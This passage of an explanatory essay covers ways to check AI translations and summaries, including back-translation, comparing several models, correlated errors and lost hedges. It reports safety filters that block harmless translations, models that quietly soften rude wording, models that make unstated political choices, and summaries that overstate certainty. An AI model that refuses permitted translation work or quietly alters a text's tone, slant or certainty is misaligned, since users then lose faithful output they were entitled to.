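Whether a hospital should prefer back-translation depends largely on how much of a burden false alarms are. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found potentially harmful errors in 8% of sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 sentences, 80 of them harmful, and sends every sentence its physicians doubt to a bilingual reviewer. Suppose physicians using back-translation catch 90% of the harmful sentences and wrongly doubt 30% of the good ones, while physicians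 using scores catch 45% and wrongly doubt 10%. The catch rates are close to the averages for the six most dangerous sentences in the table, but the false alarm rates are guesses.

The reviewer gets 348 sentences with back-translation and 128 with scores, but 8 harmful sentences reach patients with back-translation and 44 with scores. At two minutes a sentence, reviewing takes nearly 12 hours with back-translation and a little over 4 with scores, compared with 33 hours for reviewing everything. The extra hours for back-translation seem worthwhile when the text gives drug doses, but not when it is a notice about parking.

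### Readers deciding what to share

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of help for judging translations. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish. Each saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 advice with Spanish translations, half of which were safe. The participants decided, once without help and once with it, whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check it.

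One group saw coloured highlights on words that xCOMET had marked as errors. Another read a short assessment by Llama-3 70B. A third saw Google Translate's back-translation, and the fourth saw a table of questions and answers from AskQE.

| Help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
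| Model's assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

Every form of help except the highlights improved decisions significantly. The highlights were on the Spanish text, so participants could see which words were suspect but not what they meant. The question table helped most, though its lead over back-translation was small enough to be due to chance.

The model's assessment led people to abandon correct decisions nearly twice as often as back-translation did, yet participants rated the two equally helpful. A fluent explanation is easy to accept but hard to check. Readers can see the evidence in a back-translation or a question table and form their own opinion.

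Unlike the physicians, these participants improved overall with back-translation. One likely reason is that the errors were simpler. GPT-4o had made them by changing good translations in one specific way, such as leaving out a phrase, so the rest of the back-translation probably read normally. Google Translate's real errors in Chinese were messier. The researchers also chose sentences on which their five bilingual judges largely agreed. The judges agreed only moderately across the original 40 sentences, so many real decisions would be harder than those in the experiment.

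Most groups were still better at approving good translations than at spotting bad ones. For a doctor, spotting bad ones matters more, since withholding a good translation usually does less harm than handing out a dangerous one.

### Errors that grow with repetition

Repeating the round trip, or having a model polish the translation several times, may add errors. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B translated it into Thai and back. After two round trips, a single slab had only damaged the car. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a rock had come off it. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation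 following an explosion.

When Llama translated news stories, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When the researchers mixed Llama with another small model, Mistral-7B, in the same chain, the French results were worse than with either model alone, while the Thai results were better than Mistral's but worse than Llama's. Two systems in a chain don't check each other, because each works from the other's output, like interpreters in a relay.

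Repeated translation doesn't always go wrong. When the researchers reduced the randomness in Llama's output almost to zero, accuracy on the French route dropped slightly in the first two trips and then held steady. In examples from *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated English into French and back, and the versions soon became nearly identical. But a text that has stopped changing may still be inaccurate, because it may have lost a detail on the first trip that later trips won't restore.

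Larger models have the same problem when they edit documents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an account book into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) scored 94% to 97% for similarity to the original after two tasks, and 71% to 81% after 20. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the documents drew attention to them.

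These were editing tasks on fairly long documents, so the percentages don't apply directly to a translated letter. But Laban and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 judge how similar two versions of a document were, and its judgements agreed only moderately with the researchers' detailed comparison of the contents. A doctor who has a model compare her original with the back-translation may therefore miss differences she would have noticed herself.

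When a language model rewrites a text repeatedly, fine details seem to disappear first. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased hospital notes five times. The notes remained about as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on specific details. Anyone who has a model revise a translation repeatedly should compare the final version with the original, because each revision may look harmless compared with the previous one.

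### Refusals and softening

Safety filters in some systems block translations of violent or offensive text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that such filters left 109 of GPT-3.5's translations (0.55%) and 23 of PaLM-2's empty, though both are old models. A filter blocked the Czech translation of one English sentence, "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded", but not the Polish translation.

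A refusal is at least easy to notice, and a second system may well supply the missing translation. That system doesn't have to come from a different developer. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic text, and that a version with further training on translation refused less often.

Softening is harder to notice because the translation looks complete. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) compared models' translations of English texts into Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with texts by native speakers. The translations were more neutral in politeness and seldom contained very polite or very rude wording. Scores from COMETKiwi, a widely used model for rating translation quality, tended to have a weak or negative relationship with how well a translation matched the original's style, so a translation that loses the original's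 rudeness can still score highly.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes some of this to how developers train language models. People who correct machine translations are often told to remove offensive or culturally unacceptable content, and training has in effect built the same rule into the models. The book chapter adds that inoffensive text is a reasonable starting point in many situations. It would be fine for a hotel booking, but a court deciding whether a message was a threat needs the original tone.

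### Political slant and a second country's system

Translation systems may also reflect the politics of the country that produced them. The clearest evidence concerns answers to questions rather than translations. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. All groups of models sometimes refused to answer or left out important facts, mostly in ways that suited the provider's domestic audience. A model that leaves facts out of an answer may still translate them faithfully when they appear in the source text.

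*We're Cooked!* (2026) tested how eight Western, Chinese and European models translated recipes from particular cultures when the prompt described the target language only by a word such as "aggressor", "enemy", "neighbour" or "coloniser". A prompt might ask for a Ukrainian recipe in the aggressor's language, leaving the model to decide which country is the aggressor. Across 15,680 responses, the models generally picked a language instead of declining or asking which one the user meant. Western models tended to give vague reasons for their choice and Chinese models none, while Mistral Large, a French model, often referred to the conflict.

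The experiment shows that a model may make a political judgement during a translation without telling the user. But the prompts forced a choice that ordinary translation doesn't require, and choosing a language isn't the same as slanting the text. Real political speech is a better test, and *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses European Parliament speeches in 21 languages to examine whether translation quality varies with the speaker's political affiliation. It still measures quality rather than slant, since a system might translate a party's speeches badly just because they contain more slang.

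None of these studies tested whether a system from a second country exposes a slanted translation, but Krishna and Morgan's result about experts with opposite biases gives some reason to expect that it would. Their result suggests choosing systems whose developers face different political pressures. Suppose a Chinese document calls a foreign government a "puppet regime" and one system translates this as "administration". A system from a rival country is less likely to make the same change, so an English reader could notice the difference by comparing the two versions. The reader could then ask a human translator about that phrase instead of paying for a translation of the whole document.

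Comparing translations would probably work less well for detecting softening. The models in the politeness study came from several developers, and they generally drifted towards neutral wording. If an American system and a Chinese system both turn an insult into mild criticism, the reader sees two versions that agree. For a threat or an insult, the reader would do better to have someone who knows the language read the original.

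## Comparing summaries and answers from several AI systems

A lawyer with an hour for a 60-page report can ask several AI systems to summarise it and compare the summaries. Unlike most people who check a translation, she can read the original herself, but she wants to know which parts she has to read. She can also ask several systems the same question and compare their answers, but she then has to find a source to settle any disagreement.

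### Comparing claim by claim

A person comparing summaries gives every system the same document and instructions, in separate conversations so that no system can copy another's work. She splits each summary into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. "The trial cut relapses by a third in 200 adults" contains at least three: the trial cut relapses, it cut them by a third, and it had 200 adults. She lists the claims in a table with a column for each system and marks each row as an agreement, a conflict or an omission. A row is an omission if at least one summary lacks the claim. Finally, she checks the conflicts and omissions against the document.

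*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) includes five AI summaries that can be compared in this way. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 to write an abstract of the paper, which the models could not have seen during training. The five abstracts contained eight errors, each listed for only one model. GPT's abstract named Claude as the model closest to human writers, but the paper had named GPT. Claude's abstract gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven, and Gemini's got the name of a fact-checking method wrong. A reader who looked up every claim that appeared in only one abstract would have found all eight errors.

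Some of these errors would not have looked like conflicts. GPT's abstract doesn't give the number of measures, so Claude's "eight" would count as a claim that GPT omitted. A reader who looks up only the conflicts would miss errors like this. Looking up the omissions too takes much longer, because a short summary has to leave out most of the document and each system leaves out different things.

### When every summary drops the same word

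Suppose a doctor has three systems summarise a radiologist's report. The first column of this table gives the report's wording, which she does not see while comparing the summaries.

| Report | System A | System B | System C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged space behind breastbone, possibly from COPD | Enlarged space from COPD | COPD has enlarged the space | Enlarged space due to COPD | Agreement |
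| Nodule of 6 mm | 6 mm | 6 mm | 9 mm | Conflict |
| No pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Agreement |
| Repeat scan in three months | Repeat scan in three months | – | Repeat scan in three months | Omission |

She looks up the nodule and the repeat scan and gets both right. She doesn't look up COPD, a chronic lung disease, because all three systems agree about it, so she may start treating the patient for something the radiologist only suspected. She may also be more confident than if she had read a single summary.

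The example is close to a real one in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which a radiology report gave COPD as one possible explanation for such a space. The model Qwen3 (8B) dropped the "possibly" when it paraphrased the report. If one of the doctor's three systems had kept the word, she would have seen a conflict and gone back to the report. The comparison is therefore useful only to the extent that the systems are independent of one another.

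### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

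Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

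Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes on both leaderboards. More accurate models also made mistakes more like one another's, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The study doesn't establish why, but part of the reason may be that accurate models mainly miss questions with a plausible wrong option, which other accurate models are likely to choose too. A weak model also misses easy questions, where its mistakes are more scattered. A faulty answer key would have the same effect, because good models would all be marked wrong for choosing the same correct option.

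Shared mistakes also make it risky to use one AI system to judge which of the others is right. When Kim's group used one model's answers to mark the rest, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched that model's.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten models judge the same material and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, where 0 would mean no relationship. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This matches a standard formula, in which *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, here 10 / 2.89. With the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate judges made even more similar errors, including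 those from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) found a much higher correlation between models' forecasting errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how likely a "yes" was for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", perhaps because of overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences or similar architectures.

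The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If one model answers 50% to everything and another answers 60%, both are too low whenever the outcome is yes and too high whenever it is no. Their errors then correlate perfectly, even though the models have only a lack of knowledge in common. An event that nobody could have foreseen also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that lean. These are older models, but the tests of newer ones do not suggest that the problem has gone away.

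### A vote of fifteen models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) compared fifteen models' individual answers with their majority vote on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models had no internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. The majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3%, which was also below Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2.

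The researchers blame shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The fifteen models averaged about 75% accuracy, and if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote still gives the wrong answer when most models agree on it.

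The majority vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and was nearly ten percentage points better than the average one, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Someone who knows which model is best should use it, but people often don't know in a field where nobody has run such a test. They would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

Unanimous answers were also quite reliable. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they chose the same wrong option on all five, 95% of their unanimous answers were right. But the models split on the other 205 questions, so a lawyer who looked up every disagreement would have to research two-thirds of the questions. She would have less to look up if she used only the four best models, but those four also gave the most similar answers, so she would probably miss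 more of their shared mistakes. Choosing models from different companies would not necessarily help, since Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is made by the same company.

### From test questions to summaries

If two AI systems each invent a figure, the figures will probably differ, and the lawyer will see the conflict. The same applies to two interpreters who each misunderstand a sentence. Comparing summaries should therefore catch invented or garbled facts more often than the multiple-choice results suggest.

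A dropped qualification is more like a multiple-choice question with only one wrong option, because a summary either keeps the "possibly" or loses it. Suppose each of three systems drops 40% of the qualifications in a document. If they do so independently, about 6% of the qualifications will be missing from all three summaries (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they always drop the same ones, 40% will be missing from all three, and comparing the summaries will reveal none of the omissions.

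A system that summarises a document also has the text to work from, while the models in the Colombian test had to rely on memory. Some of the hardest questions in that test concerned a ruling issued after the models' training, or a resolution that the researchers had not supplied. Summaries avoid this cause of shared error as long as every system gets the whole document. But when people ask about published research, systems often have only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. Several systems that read the same abstract could all overstate the result, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

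Forecasting is less like summarising, since no document contains the answer. Spiro's correlation is therefore a poor guide to how often two summaries share an error. The shared lean towards "yes" is more relevant, because it shows that systems from three companies can be biased in the same direction.

### Choosing models that fail differently

The way a model writes may be a slightly better guide to its independence than the company that made it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou collected up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of answers with software that saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. The researchers repeated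 this with the characters scrambled, then subtracted the savings that came only from the mix of characters to isolate those that came from their order.

They then checked which pairs of models chose the same wrong answers in ten unrelated tests. In all ten, pairs that were further apart on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Similarity of meaning alone did not help predict shared failure, which was 0.141 at one extreme of similarity and 0.139 at the other.

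The relationship is consistent but weak, with an average correlation of −0.216, so it could easily mislead someone choosing a particular pair. Even the most distant pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou leave open whether a group of distant models performs better. A lawyer would probably learn more by testing the candidate systems on a few reports she knows well and noting which qualifications each one drops.

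### What AI summaries leave out

*OmitEHR* (2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of medical records, and describes a program for finding them. The program learns from clinicians' older summaries which kinds of sentence they consider worth including, then searches the patient's record for such sentences that the AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its results for 25 hospital admissions. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a check that used only language models.

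The program works from the record, so it can find a fact that every AI system would have left out. Comparing summaries can reveal an omission only if another system included the missing fact. Omissions are harder to find than additions, even for a checker that has the source. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), a detector was good at finding text that a model had added to a bug report summary but missed more of what the model had removed, because an omission leaves no text in the summary to check.

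Summaries of research often leave out the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: a result about the people studied became one about people in general, a result in the past tense was restated in the present tense, or a description became a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Asking the models for accuracy made overgeneralisation more likely.

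For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by expert human writers. The researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, so some may have been true, but a reader who asks for a summary wants to know what the article concluded.

The Claude models in the study (Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet) had the lowest rates, at no more than 20%, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. A reader comparing a Claude summary with a ChatGPT-4o summary would therefore have had a fair chance of seeing a difference, provided she treated "patients improved" and "patients improve" as different claims. Comparing ChatGPT-4o with Llama would have been less useful. If one model broadens 60% of conclusions and another broadens 70%, at least 30% of all the conclusions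 must be broadened by both, however independent the models are.

The models also differed in how accurately they summarized news. In an earlier test cited by Peters and Chin-Yee, ChatGPT misrepresented the news in 15% of its summaries, Perplexity in 17%, Copilot in 27% and Gemini in 34%. These rates could help a reader choose an assistant, but they don't show whether the assistants got the same stories wrong.

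Belem and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about lost hedges. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 (8B) rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. When the models rewrote single scientific findings as news, they changed the degree of certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. Larger models also did this, GPT-5.4 in 46% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 56%.

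The five smaller models also summarised, paraphrased and simplified whole abstracts. Across these tasks, 15% to 25% of claims changed in certainty, and in every model increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, rated certainty. On single sentences it matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual rater did, but the researchers validated it less thoroughly on whole documents.

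A shared tendency towards more certainty is a problem for the doctor with three summaries, because when one system drops a "possibly", another rarely adds a doubt to balance it. This tendency doesn't show that all the systems drop the same "possibly", and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Telling the models to preserve the original's certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in the scientific tasks, but the certainty of about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed. Balanced errors are better for comparison because the systems are then more likely to contradict each other.

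### Disagreement as a cheap warning

Even when agreement proves little, comparison can still be worthwhile if disagreement points to errors. Several tests support this. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that calculates the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. If that probability is very low, the question goes to a stronger model. This achieved much of the improvement that the stronger model would have brought, at a fraction of the cost of using it every time. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that picks out the key facts in a generated text, asks questions about them and checks whether the answers stay the same within one model and across several. It detected invented facts more accurately than comparable methods, and with less computing.

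Asking one system the same question several times is a weaker check. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) measured how much repeated answers to general-knowledge questions varied. When a wrong answer and a right one were picked at random, the wrong one came from the more variable set 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Variation did not help detect errors that the model repeated each time, though this is partly true by definition. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

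A different model may not repeat the first one's error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested agreement between models on seven sets of problems and reports that combining models improves accuracy only as far as it makes their errors less correlated. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) describes a method that compares models in detail, but warns that agreement may amplify biases they share.

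Most of these tests concern wrong facts, so they are a poor guide to how many dropped qualifications a second summary would expose. To find dropped qualifications, the lawyer has to start from the report. Suppose three summaries of her 60 pages contain 40 different claims, 15 of which involve a conflict or an omission. Looking up those 15 at two minutes each takes half an hour. She could spend the rest of her hour searching the report for words such as "may", "possibly", "except" and "unless", and checking whether the summary she means to use keeps each important one. The same search would have led the doctor to the "possibly" before COPD, which all three of her summaries had dropped.
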